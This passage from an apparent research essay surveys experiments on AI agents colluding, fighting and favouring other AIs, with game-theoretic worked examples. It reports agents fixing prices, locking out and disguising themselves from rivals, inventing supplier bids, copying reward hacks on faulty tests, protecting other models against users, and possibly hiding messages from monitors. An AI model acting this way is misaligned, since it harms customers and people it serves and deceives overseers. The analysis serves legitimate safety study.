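These tools work best for narrow promises. People could check that a program will release a payment when a vaccine passes a trial. It would be far harder to prove that an AI will treat people well for the next century, because nobody knows how to state that as a condition a program can test. Ruthenis's argument about successors applies most strongly to broad promises like this.

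Two AIs that wanted to share the universe would need broad promises too. If they understood each other's networks much better than humans could with AI tools, they could make a pact that humans could not join. Humans could still make narrower deals with either AI, as long as it wanted something from humans and could not simply take it.

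## Whether AI agents collude or fight when tested

AIs can also cooperate without a binding agreement if they expect to deal with each other again. Researchers have mostly tested this by having AI agents set prices, since economists can calculate the competitive price and the price a cartel would want. In other experiments, agents received conflicting instructions, faced one-off dilemmas or saw their teammates cheat.

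### When sellers can keep prices high

Suppose n sellers sell the same product, which costs each of them the same to make, and customers always buy the cheapest. If all the sellers charge the monopoly price, they make a total profit of M per round, or M/n each. A seller that charges one cent less wins every customer and earns almost M. The others then permanently cut their prices to cost, so nobody makes a profit again.

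Whether undercutting pays depends on the discount factor, δ, which measures how much a dollar in the next round is worth now. If δ is 0.9, next round's dollar is worth 90 cents, either because the seller is impatient or because there is a 10 per cent chance that the market will close first. Sharing the monopoly profit is then worth

M/n + δM/n + δ²M/n + … = M / (n(1 − δ)),

while undercutting is worth M. Sharing is at least as good if 1 / (n(1 − δ)) ≥ 1, which means that δ must be at least 1 − 1/n.

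| Number of sellers | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest discount factor that sustains the monopoly price | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.8 | 0.875 | 0.95 |

Each additional seller makes the high price harder to sustain, because it reduces every seller's share but not the profit from undercutting.

Slow detection has a similar effect. If the others take k rounds to react, the undercutter earns M in each of those rounds, and the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 1 − 1/n. For three sellers, the threshold is about 0.67. With a discount factor of 0.9, they can sustain the monopoly price if they react within three rounds (0.9³ ≈ 0.73) but not if they take four (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66).

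Impatience rarely prevents collusion when software changes prices every day. At an interest rate of 10 per cent a year, the daily discount factor is about 0.9997, which would be high enough to sustain collusion among more than 3,000 sellers. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) add in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* that collusion is easier when newcomers struggle to enter the market and regulatory oversight is weak.

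Even when all these conditions hold, pricing at cost is also an equilibrium, so the theory cannot predict which price AI sellers will reach.

### The prices that AI sellers reach

In 2020, the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues simulated sellers that set prices by Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that estimates how much each action will eventually earn. The sellers learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. But *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) notes that such programs often need long training and that competitors may be able to exploit them. The language models that Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer tested in 2024 reached high prices much faster.

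These early experiments mostly used identical or very similar sellers. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the sellers. They ran their agents on DeepSeek-R1, an openly available reasoning model, and told them to maximise profit over either a long or a short period. The agents could see their own sales and profits but did not know how customers would respond to a price.

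| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two impatient agents | about 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one impatient agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on its rival's past prices | 7% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program that keeps adapting | 8% |
| Two patient agents, one using a larger model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
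| Five patient agents | 3% |

The results mostly fit the theory, although prices rose when a third seller joined. Even five sellers should be able to keep prices high if they are patient enough. The larger groups may have failed because they struggled to settle on a price without talking, rather than because undercutting was too tempting.

The same results give mixed support to Drexler's claim that variety among AIs disrupts collusion. Prices fell when the agents differed in patience, data or type of algorithm, but not when one used a larger model. The larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. Keppo and colleagues also cite evidence from outside the laboratory that pricing software raises margins only when all local competitors adopt it.

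How a seller uses its model can matter as much as which model it chooses. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied sellers of identical products. Some agents read the full recent history, including their rivals' prices, and chose one price per round. These agents kept prices high against each other. Others read only a summary of past results and chose a set of probabilities for different prices, which the seller then used for the next 25 rounds. Against copies of themselves, these agents moved towards the competitive price.

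When Bichler and colleagues mixed different kinds of agents, one sometimes held a high price while the other repeatedly charged a little less, and both prices could remain above cost. A regulator who inspected only the models and their instructions could easily miss this, because much of the difference in pricing comes from the information the agents receive and how often they act.

Bichler and colleagues also tested older learning programs, and 25 of 28 pairings ended near the competitive price after ten million rounds. This differs from Calvano's result partly because Calvano's sellers did not offer identical products. Later researchers found that collusion among such programs depends on details such as how much they experiment. Language models are more worrying because they can keep prices high in a market where most of the older programs compete.

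### Agreeing, matching and thinking alike

In August 2026, Anthropic reported a pricing game among three to eight agents. Each paid the same wholesale price and tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. In the first round, one wrote to the others that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public list of offers.

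At least three processes can lead sellers to charge the same high price.

| Process | What the agents do | What would disrupt it |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate agreement | Discuss a price and promise to charge it | Blocking messages, or giving agents a reason to break their word |
| Tacit matching | Watch and follow each other's prices, expecting a cut to start a price war | Hiding or delaying information about prices |
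| Identical choices | Reason alike and independently choose the same price | Replacing some of the agents with a different model |

The version of Anthropic's game with a private channel clearly involved deliberate agreement. The version without one could have involved tacit matching, identical choices made independently, or both. Replacing one agent with a different model would help distinguish them, because a different model could still learn to match prices but would be less likely to choose the same price independently. Prices stayed high when Keppo and colleagues paired two models of different sizes, which suggests matching, though both were versions of DeepSeek-R1.

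Anthropic found agents making many identical choices outside the pricing game. When it started 30 copies of a model on the same project at once, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. In another experiment, agents shared a system that could run only a limited number of jobs. They all tried to get ahead by sending requests many times a second, and in one run the system accepted only 117 of their 2.4 million requests.

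Anthropic's agents all defected together in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and Anthropic treats this as another case of agents making the same choice. The same tendency can keep prices high in one game and leave every player worse off in another, depending on which choice the agents converge on.

Deliberate agreement is the process most likely to matter among more capable AIs with different goals. Rival sellers already have conflicting goals, since each wants the profit for itself, but they can all gain from a deal. More capable agents could probably find better deals and hide them more effectively, but they would still need a reason to keep their promises.

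Tacit matching would also work among AIs with different goals. It leaves no messages for supervisors to intercept, but it requires many rounds in which each AI can see and punish what the others do. It could help AIs keep prices high or divide up customers for years, but it would be much less useful for a single attempt to take power.

Identical choices are the weakest evidence that AIs with different goals would ally. Two copies of an AI may choose the same price because they have the same goal, and they might choose differently if their goals changed. Ruthenis expects highly capable AIs to reason alike even when their goals differ, but reasoning alike would not necessarily make them cooperate.

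### Copies with conflicting instructions

Anthropic tested what happens when copies of the same model have incompatible aims by having three agents rewrite one program in different languages. The agents did not know about each other at first. Each had its own computer, and the program ran on a fourth. Anthropic watched them for four hours and repeated the test 120 times with each model.

All the models soon assumed that somebody was deliberately obstructing them. They locked one another out of accounts, shut down one another's programs and disguised their own. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to make its program look like a rival's so that the rival's defences would ignore it. Agents running on the same model still fought when they had different instructions.

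Anthropic classified each run as ending in force, passivity, truce or no settlement. In most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, either one agent locked out the others or the four hours passed without a settlement. With Mythos 5, a newer and more capable model, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce that all three agents accepted.

The improvement does not seem to come from capability alone. Some Mythos agents locked out their rivals and only later reversed this and made peace, so the model's skill also let it use force more quickly. Anthropic thinks an important difference is whether an agent considers how others will see its actions. The agents often stopped fighting once they realised the others were following conflicting instructions and not hostile. This resembles Goldstein's account of war, in which two sides can fail to find a deal because they misjudge each other.

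After reaching a truce, the agents in many successful runs removed their hostile code, explained the problem and asked a human to step in, leaving the decision to people. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents instead settled the matter themselves through a performance contest.

The agent programming in Rust proposed the contest partly because it expected Rust to win, and it tried to choose measures that would favour Rust without making this obvious.

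The truces are encouraging evidence that AIs can stop a damaging conflict, but the stakes were low. The agents disagreed about a programming language because of their instructions, and losing did not threaten any goal they had pursued before. An AI with lasting goals of its own might be less willing to concede.

### Cartels in a simulated vending business

Vending-Bench Arena gives agents more opportunity to bargain and cheat. In this simulation by Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company, several models run competing vending machines at the same location for a simulated year. They can email each other, and customers almost always choose the cheapest drinks. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price-fixing cartel in the simulation.

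Opus 4.7 and another Anthropic model, Mythos Preview, also formed cartels and behaved deceptively. Anthropic attributed such behaviour to training in business skills and in resisting hostile agents. It left this training out of Opus 4.8, and Anderson reports that the behaviour disappeared.

*Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) gives a less favourable account. It reports no deception or power-seeking by Opus 4.8, but the model still fixed prices, less often than earlier models did. In one run it agreed to a competitor's proposal, raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34 per cent and later noted that "the collusion held perfectly". It also threatened competitors with a price war if they broke a deal, the punishment that sustains high prices in the theory of collusion.

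Opus 4.8 also did worse at business than Opus 4.7, sending roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers and accepting prices about twice as high from legitimate ones. If the missing training caused this, developers may find it hard to make an agent that resists exploitation without also making it more willing to exploit others.

Price-fixing increased again with the next model, Claude Fable 5. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), it was the only model to propose a cartel in five Arena runs. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 always refused. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. This difference is suggestive but not conclusive, since a gap this large would occur about one time in ten if the two models were equally likely to collude.

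Despite its cartels, Fable 5 earned less in the Arena than either competitor. A cartel can raise everyone's prices while its founder earns less than the other members, especially if they cheat.

In a later test with models from three companies, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and immediately broke the agreement. According to TechCrunch's account, quoted in Reece (2026), Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks for less than $2.15, when all the models were paying $1.50 a bottle. After Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, agreed, Sol lowered its own price to $2.14.

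Suppose the three machines have 300 customers a day, who all buy the cheapest drink. If every model keeps to $2.15, each sells 100 bottles and makes $65. If only Sol drops to $2.14, it sells all 300 and makes $192, almost three days' profit from the cartel. Over a simulated year, cheating would be a mistake if the others reacted the next day with a lasting price war. It could still pay if they reacted slowly or were about to cheat too.

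Opus 5 had the highest average final balance, $11,182, ahead of Sol, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) adds that Opus 5 invented bids from suppliers. The agents made a deal quickly but could not trust each other, which supports the view that AIs from different developers would have trouble keeping a pact without better ways to enforce it.

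It is unclear how well the Arena predicts behaviour in real markets, because the models often recognised that they were in a simulation. Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but proposed it later in the same run. When Opus 4.8 refused to collude, it usually seemed to be avoiding a penalty, while the older Sonnet 4.5 had refused on ethical grounds. A model that refuses only because it might be caught could behave worse as it gets better at avoiding detection.

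### Dilemmas that happen only once

Sellers can punish cheating later, but an AI advising a government in a crisis may have only one decision to make. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 high-stakes situations based on a catalogue of AI risks. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival country faces the same choice. Each model played against a copy of itself and could not communicate with it.

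| Game | The problem | Best total result |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Each side gains by defecting, whatever the other does | 47% |
| Battle of the Sexes | Both want to make the same choice but disagree about which | 47% |
| Stag hunt | Cooperation is best but risky if the other side backs out | 57% |
| Chicken | Each wants the other to give way, and both lose badly if neither does | 77% |
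| Coordination | Both only need to make the same choice | 80% |

Across all the situations, including a few with no conflict, the models reached the best total result 61 per cent of the time, but they varied widely. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated with a copy of itself in 98 per cent of cases, while xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 2 per cent. Cobben and colleagues found no clear link between capability and cooperation.

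How the situation was described also mattered. When models saw only the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma, with no story, they defected about 91 per cent of the time. This helps explain why other researchers have found that recent models defect so consistently in simple games. Models may cooperate more when they can see who would suffer, but another agent might be able to undermine that cooperation by describing the same choice in terms of payoffs.

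Cooperation was also less common between different models. The share of best results fell by about 6 percentage points on average, and the most cooperative models lost the most. A model that cooperates with its copies may therefore be easy for another company's model to exploit.

Cobben and colleagues then added different kinds of help to the descriptions. In a test with six models, a trusted mediator who privately recommended an action to each side raised the share of best results by 31 percentage points. Humans might be able to fill this role if both AIs trusted them, but the AIs could also appoint another AI.

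Contracts improved the overall result by only 3 points and made Chicken much more dangerous. The share of cases in which neither side gave way rose from 6 to 38 per cent with contracts and to 26 per cent with messages. A model that expected the other side to give way often pressed ahead, and its copy did the same. Better communication can therefore make conflict more likely when an AI takes advantage of a promise to hold back.

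### Cheating that spreads

Agents can also join in misconduct without gaining anything from one another. Vaid (2026) studied how cheating spread among 20,111 agents in 17 experiments in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. The agents had to solve programming problems, but one of the tests that checked their code was faulty. An agent could act honestly, by reporting the test or submitting correct code that failed it, or it could cheat and break its instructions by writing code just to pass the test.

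When agents worked alone, 7 per cent of them cheated. In teams, where agents could read a record of their teammates' work, 4 per cent cheated if the record contained only honest work, compared with 94 per cent if it contained a cheat that the system had accepted.

An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34 per cent of the agents that saw them still cheated. Agents may treat acceptance of a cheat as permission, but even a rejected cheat shows them how to pass the test. Vaid found support for both explanations. Among agents that had not seen an example, 30 of 68 cheated when told that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 that were not told this.

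Vaid also arranged agents in networks of 256, where each could see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Over three rounds, the overall cheating rate rose from 11 to 30 per cent.

Warnings from honest agents worked best before the system had accepted a cheat. In one experiment with a cheating teammate, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody warned them, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two warnings. But if the record showed that the system had accepted the cheat, 82 per cent of agents cheated even after a warning.

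Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This is better evidence that honest informers are possible than a model's statement that it would inform. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so the company that made a model is not a reliable guide to how the model will behave.

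During the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, some of OpenAI's agents likewise cited what their peers were doing as a reason to continue, according to Anderson.

Copying of this kind could spread among capable AIs with different goals if they all found the same method useful. Vaid's results do not show that it would give them a shared goal or loyalty to each other. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation 70 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for agents that had not. When a new agent took over with only the first one's notes, the difference was smaller, at 39 per cent compared with 32. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

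### What can restrain collusion

Governments have long experience fighting human cartels. Idowu and colleagues sort governments' methods into sanctions, rewards for informers, monitoring, market design and governance, and consider how each might work with AI agents.

The collusion condition indicates roughly how large a fine must be to deter collusion. Suppose three sellers with a discount factor of 0.9 share a monopoly profit of 90 per round. Each earns 30 per round, which is worth 300 over time, while undercutting is worth 90. If a regulator catches the cartel in one round out of ten and the sellers resume colluding afterwards, fining each seller 100 reduces its expected profit to 20 per round. Colluding is then worth 200 over time, still more than the 90 from undercutting, so the cartel survives. Undercutting becomes more profitable if the fine exceeds 210 and the undercutter doesn't have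 to pay it.

Developers can impose a similar penalty during training. Idowu and colleagues describe simulations in which a penalty for charging more than the market average reduced collusion almost to zero. But fines and bans are harder to apply to software than to firms. An operator could change a banned agent slightly and bring it back under another name. Investigators may also be unable to tell which agent or training decision caused the collusion.

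A reward for informing makes it more profitable for a seller to betray the others. In the example, a seller would gain by undercutting the others and reporting them if the reward were above 210. The European Commission used this method against a cartel of lorry makers. MAN revealed the cartel and avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion, while the others paid €2.93 billion in total.

One proposal would protect an AI seller that cuts its price first. If the others retaliate, a public authority would make up the seller's lost revenue. Retaliation would then no longer deter undercutting, and if the sellers understand this in advance, the authority may never have to pay. Agents could still abuse such schemes by making false reports or by taking turns to collude and collect the reward. Idowu and colleagues add that an agent cannot inform on a cartel if it does not recognise its own behaviour as collusion.

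Changing what agents can see may be more effective against sellers that match prices without an agreement. Sealed bids prevent sellers from reacting to each other's prices, and delayed or combined data makes it harder for them to tell when one seller has undercut the others. In the experiment by Keppo and colleagues, giving one seller less data reduced the price increase from 22 to 7 per cent. But customers need to compare prices, so a regulator cannot hide them from everyone.

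New competitors can disrupt a stable market. Three French mobile operators avoided offering cheap plans until a fourth company entered in 2012. Then all three introduced low-cost brands. An AI marketplace could similarly bring in new agents or mix models from different developers. This should make agents less likely to make identical choices, but agents that can talk to each other may invite the newcomers to collude.

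AI agents are easier to monitor than humans in one way, because operators can record every message and action. But identical prices do not prove an agreement when many sellers use the same model, and agents may be able to hide messages inside ordinary text. Harm can also arise without a deal between sellers. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites a study in which online platforms and sellers independently learned complementary ways to exploit the biases of AI shopping agents.

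Anderson warns that training agents to avoid a monitor's disapproval may teach them to misbehave more subtly, or to collude to hide their misbehavior. Random audits and monitors built on a different developer's model would make both harder. People would also have to decide which forms of cooperation to allow, since a rule strict enough to stop every cartel might also have stopped the truces in Anthropic's codebase experiment.

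All these methods depend on someone being able to fine agents, exclude them from a market or shut them down. Human institutions can do this to today's pricing agents. If AIs became too powerful for people to exclude, such penalties would do little to deter them unless other AIs helped with enforcement.

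## Whether AI agents favour other AIs over people

An AI might side with other AIs because it gains from doing so, as sellers in a price cartel do, or because it prefers AIs to people. Ruthenis's case for an alliance depends only on the first motive. A preference could still affect how AIs treat people when the AIs have nothing at stake, and it might hold an alliance together when a member could gain by betraying it.

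A mild preference for other AIs would not be enough to make an AI keep its word to one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose A values B's payoff at a fraction w of its own. If B cooperates, the outcome is worth 3 + 3w to A if it cooperates and 5 if it defects, so A keeps a promise to cooperate only if w is above two-thirds.

### Groups with arbitrary names

Around 1970 the psychologist Henri Tajfel sorted people into meaningless groups and found that they favoured their own group when dividing rewards. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, ran a similar experiment with 64 agents using GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. Each agent divided points between two others by choosing from a scale of 13 options. It knew only the recipients' groups and received no points itself. In one version, the middle option gave each recipient 12 points, and the option at one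 end gave one 18 and the other 6. In a harsher version, the most biased option gave one recipient 12 points and took 21 from the other.

When both groups consisted of AI agents, the agents favoured their own group in every version of the experiment. The bias disappeared when the researchers told them that everyone in the other group was human. No humans took part, so the experiment tested only how agents responded to that description.

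These agents gave less to AIs outside their own group and treated supposed humans more fairly, so they were not favouring AIs as such. But the bias returned when the researchers altered the agents' stored beliefs to make them doubt the others were human. In the version with the even split of 12 points, the average choice then moved close to an option that gave 16 points to the agent's own group and 8 to the other.

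Wang and colleagues infer that the model had learned a norm of fairness towards humans but applied it only when it recognised someone as human. If they are right, people could lose this protection online, where an agent often cannot tell a person from a program.

The agents in this experiment gave up nothing by favouring their group. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) tested whether having to give something up would change the result, using fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models. Agents in two groups with arbitrary names divided ten points between a member of their own group and a member of the other. Among the twelve OpenAI models with a large bias, showing the group names typically widened the gap between the two recipients by about 6 points. The effect fell to about 2 points when agents could keep points for themselves.

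Seeing what others had done affected the agents more. Chen gave them invented records of ten earlier rounds, then measured how many more points they gave their own group than the other group.

| Model | Each group had favoured itself | Everyone had split evenly | Own group had favoured the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 | −5.9 |
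| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 |

All fifteen OpenAI models favoured the other group after seeing their own group do so. Chen concludes that the agents were conforming to what they had observed and had no fixed attachment to their group. When Astra, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 played without an invented record, they split the points evenly almost every time, so they saw no favouritism to copy.

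How others had treated an agent could also outweigh group membership. When a member of the agent's own group had been stingy to it and an outsider had been generous, eleven of the fifteen OpenAI models gave more to the outsider. The other four, the smallest, still favoured their own group.

Chen's groups contained no humans. If the same mechanism applied to humans, AIs that watched other AIs shortchange people might do the same, much as Vaid's agents copied cheating. They might equally copy fair treatment. Opus 5.5 copied generosity to outsiders more readily than favouritism.

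### A taste for text written by models

AIs could also disadvantage people without knowing who they are dealing with. For *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Language models wrote a second description of each item. Five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then chose which of two items to recommend, without being told that one description came from a model. The researchers presented each pair in both orders, because models often favour whichever option comes first.

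The table shows how often the models and a group of human judges chose the item with the model-written description.

| Item | GPT-4's text: models | GPT-4's text: humans | GPT-3.5's text: models | GPT-3.5's text: humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% | 66% | 29% |
| Papers | 78% | 61% | 60% | 49% |
| Films | 70% | 58% | 56% | 57% |

The models may prefer AI-written text partly because it is better written. The human judges also preferred GPT-4's abstracts and film summaries, and the models chose them only 17 and 12 percentage points more often than people did, respectively. Quality is a much less convincing explanation for the product advertisements, because most people preferred the human-written ones while the models overwhelmingly chose the AI-written ones.

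The human comparison is weak, however. It came from 13 research assistants, about six for each type of item, rather than from real customers. In *Reply to Yu et al*, Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) agree that larger and more varied groups of judges are needed. They also accept that models may be responding to a style rather than to the writer's identity. They argue that this would still harm people, because a model would be treating the style of an advertisement as evidence about the product.

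In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) used the same data to test whether models prefer their own writing to other models' writing, as they might if they were loyal to themselves. For products, models chose their own text over the human version 78.8 per cent of the time, and other models' text over the human version 77.5 per cent of the time. Across all three types of item, the estimated advantage for a model's own text was 1.9 points, which could easily be chance. The test would very probably have detected an advantage of 5 points, but might well have missed one much smaller than 3. Żatuchin has a business interest in the question because he runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, but anyone can check his figures against the public data.

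Results differ in studies of other tasks. The University of Maryland (2026) described an experiment on more than 2,200 résumés in which models preferred résumés they had written themselves to those written by people or by competing models. Such a preference would hurt human applicants, but it would also lead each AI to favour itself over other AIs.

Models also do not reliably trust AIs more than people. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, by Bo, Mok and Anderson, asked eight models to delegate decisions to either a human expert or an algorithm and found no consistent preference for either.

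AI assistants' preference for model-written text would matter most if they did much of the world's buying and hiring. People could gain the same advantage as an AI seller by having a model rewrite their advertisements, so those who could not or would not use one would lose out first. Laurito and colleagues also warn that if AI agents became independent traders, the bias could gradually marginalise people. That would speed up Critch's production web, in which automated companies increasingly deal with each other, even if the AIs had no preference for dealing with other AIs.

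### When the other player is a copy

In a public goods game, players decide how much to contribute to a shared fund. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, gave each of two models 10 points a round for 20 rounds. The game multiplied their total contribution by 1.6 and split it equally between them. A model that contributed C points earned (10 − C) + 0.8T, where T was the total contribution. Each point returned only 0.8 to its contributor, so in a single round each model earned the most by keeping everything. But each earned 16 points if both contributed everything, compared with 10 if both contributed nothing.

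The researchers told some models that they were playing another AI agent and falsely told others that they were playing themselves. This changed average contributions by up to 4 points, in directions that are hard to explain as favouritism. When both players were instructed to put the common good first, GPT-4o contributed 2.3 points less if told it was playing itself. When both were instructed to maximise their own payoff, it contributed 3.0 points more. These differences shrank to 0.5 points less and 0.1 points more after the researchers reworded the instructions and stopped reminding the models whom they were playing.

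In a separate test, four real copies of a model played together. Claude Sonnet 4 contributed up to 2.5 points more when it knew it was playing with copies of itself and was instructed to help the group. None of the tests included a supposed human opponent, so they cannot show whether models treat copies of themselves better than people.

A later experiment gives clearer evidence of why models cooperate with similar partners. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar they were to the other player in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Six always defected at 0 per cent similarity, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent, and always cooperated at 100 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80 per cent similarity and stopped cooperating as similarity rose further.

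The models' written reasoning was mostly about their own payoffs and rarely about the welfare of both players. Some models treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice. If the other player makes the same choice as A with probability p and otherwise defects, then with the payoffs used for A and B, cooperating is worth 3p to A and defecting is worth 1, so A should cooperate if p is above one-third. If the other player instead makes the same choice with probability p and otherwise does the opposite, cooperating is still worth 3p but defecting is worth p + 5(1 − p), so A should cooperate only if p is above about 0.71.

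Ruthenis expects superintelligences to reason this way, and it requires no affection. But the mechanism was unreliable in these tests. Some models responded even to similarity scores that were random noise, and cooperation became much harder with more than two players.

### Signs of something like loyalty

Two other findings look more like a preference for AIs. *Utility Engineering* (2025) inferred models' values from many hypothetical choices. For each good, such as lives saved, the researchers fitted a curve U(N) = a ln(N) + b, where N is the quantity, and used the curves to calculate how much of one good a model would trade for another. GPT-4o's choices placed the wellbeing of other AI agents above that of some humans, and lives in Pakistan above lives in the United States, a preference the model might deny if asked directly. The choices had no consequences for the model, and Chen's results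 suggest that such choices can greatly exaggerate a bias.

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that models from several companies acted to protect other models even when this conflicted with their users' goals. The researchers told Fortune (2026) that the cause might be a general reluctance to harm other agents or "something resembling AI solidarity". A test that put a person at equal risk could help tell these explanations apart, because a model that is generally reluctant to cause harm should protect the person too.

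### How people treat AI players

People may give AIs a reason to treat them differently from other AIs. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) summarises earlier research showing that people tend to care less about a machine's payoff than a person's and trust machines less to act generously. In some one-off games, people expected an AI to cooperate as often as a human would, but cooperated with it less and felt less guilty about exploiting it.

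Erlei's experiment simulated a market in which customers paid experts to solve problems the customers could not diagnose themselves. When the experts had no duty to solve the problem, people were less likely to approach an AI expert than a human one. Their caution was sensible, since the AI experts consistently tried to cheat. AI customers were at least as wary, and they completed no successful deals with AI experts who had no such duty.

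Chatting with an AI can make people more willing to cooperate with it. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people played repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas, most of them against GPT-5.2. People cooperated with the AI in 49 per cent of rounds without chat, 84 per cent with chat before the first round, and 85 per cent with chat before every round. With chat before every round, they cooperated about 8 percentage points more often with the AI than others did with a human partner, though the difference was barely significant and had faded by the last games. The experiment did not include pairs of people who could not chat, so it does not show whether, without chat, people would have cooperated less with the AI than with a human.

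People most often played tit for tat with a human partner, but with GPT-5.2 they most often cooperated whatever it did. GPT-5.2 rarely defected first, so people lost little by trusting it. An AI that was trying to exploit them could have done much better, especially since participants carried out their threats to punish defection only about half the time.

Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, reviews fifteen studies and finds that models are often fairer and more cooperative than humans, but worse at games that require coordination. In one single-round Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-3.5 cooperated 65 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for people. Most of the models are old, and some of the studies had no human participants of their own. In Kundu and colleagues' version of the game without similarity scores, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time, so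 the generosity of early models may not carry over to newer ones.

### From prompted models to superintelligence

These experiments are weak evidence about superintelligences in either direction. Small changes to the instructions, the record of earlier play or the choice of model could remove or reverse a bias, which suggests that most of what the researchers measured was not a lasting goal. In Yudkowsky's and Ruthenis's arguments, AIs cooperate for gain, so finding that AIs have no fondness for each other would not refute them. For the same reason, a model's fairness to people when points are at stake is little guide to what a much more capable AI would do if it could safely take everything.

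If a superintelligence did inherit a liking for other AIs, humans would find it harder to recruit as an informer. In the earlier example, humans had to offer an AI with linear utility 10 per cent of everything to match a plot worth 0.09. The AI's partners would expect 0.3 × (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1) = 0.21 from the plot, because they would keep half if they honoured their promise and everything if they broke it. If the AI valued its partners' gains at a tenth of its own, the plot would be worth 0.111 to it, and humans would have to offer 12 per cent. If it valued them at half, humans would have to offer 22 per cent.

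## How much a stronger bargainer can take from a weaker one

An AI that has a reason to deal with humans may still leave them very little. In one version of the game with two AIs and humanity, any share for humanity from 0 to 20 was stable, and the outcome depended on bargaining. Economists have two standard theories about where a deal will fall in such a range.

### Splitting the gain from a deal

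Suppose an AI and a human can make 100 together. Without a deal, the AI gets 60 and the human gets nothing. The Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, picks the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their disagreement points. If a is the AI's share and h is the human's, it maximises

(a − 60) × (h − 0), where a + h = 100.

If both sides have linear utility, the product of their gains is largest when they gain equally. The deal adds 40 to what the AI could get anyway, so each side gains 20, and the split is 80 to 20. The product is 20 × 20 = 400, compared with 300 for a split of 70 to 30 or 90 to 10.

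Nash derived the rule from four conditions, and it is the only rule that meets them all. *Game Theory* (Ozdaglar, 2005) sets out the conditions with a proof. The first is that no other deal can make one side better off without hurting the other. The second is that two bargainers in identical positions get the same. The third is that the deal stays the same if utility is measured on a different scale, and the fourth is that it stays the same if options the bargainers would not have chosen are removed.

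The table shows how the split changes with the bargainers' circumstances.

| Change to the example | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 20 |
| The human would get 20 without a deal | 70 | 30 |
| The AI can make the human lose 20 if there is no deal | 90 | 10 |
| The human's utility is the square root of the share | 87 | 13 |
| The AI can get its 60 only by walking out | 60 | 40 |

The human with square-root utility gets less because the first few units matter most to someone who has nothing, so the human has a lot to lose by holding out for more and risking the deal.

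The last row differs because Nash's disagreement point is what a side gets if the talks collapse by chance. An alternative that a side can get only by walking out has a weaker effect. *Nash bargaining with endogenous outside options* (Talamàs, 2019) gives the example of a graduate and an employer who can create $1 together. They split it evenly unless one of them can get more than half elsewhere. Similarly, an AI splitting 100 gets 60 if it has an offer of 60 elsewhere, but only the usual 50 if its offer is 40, because nobody would believe its threat to leave for less.

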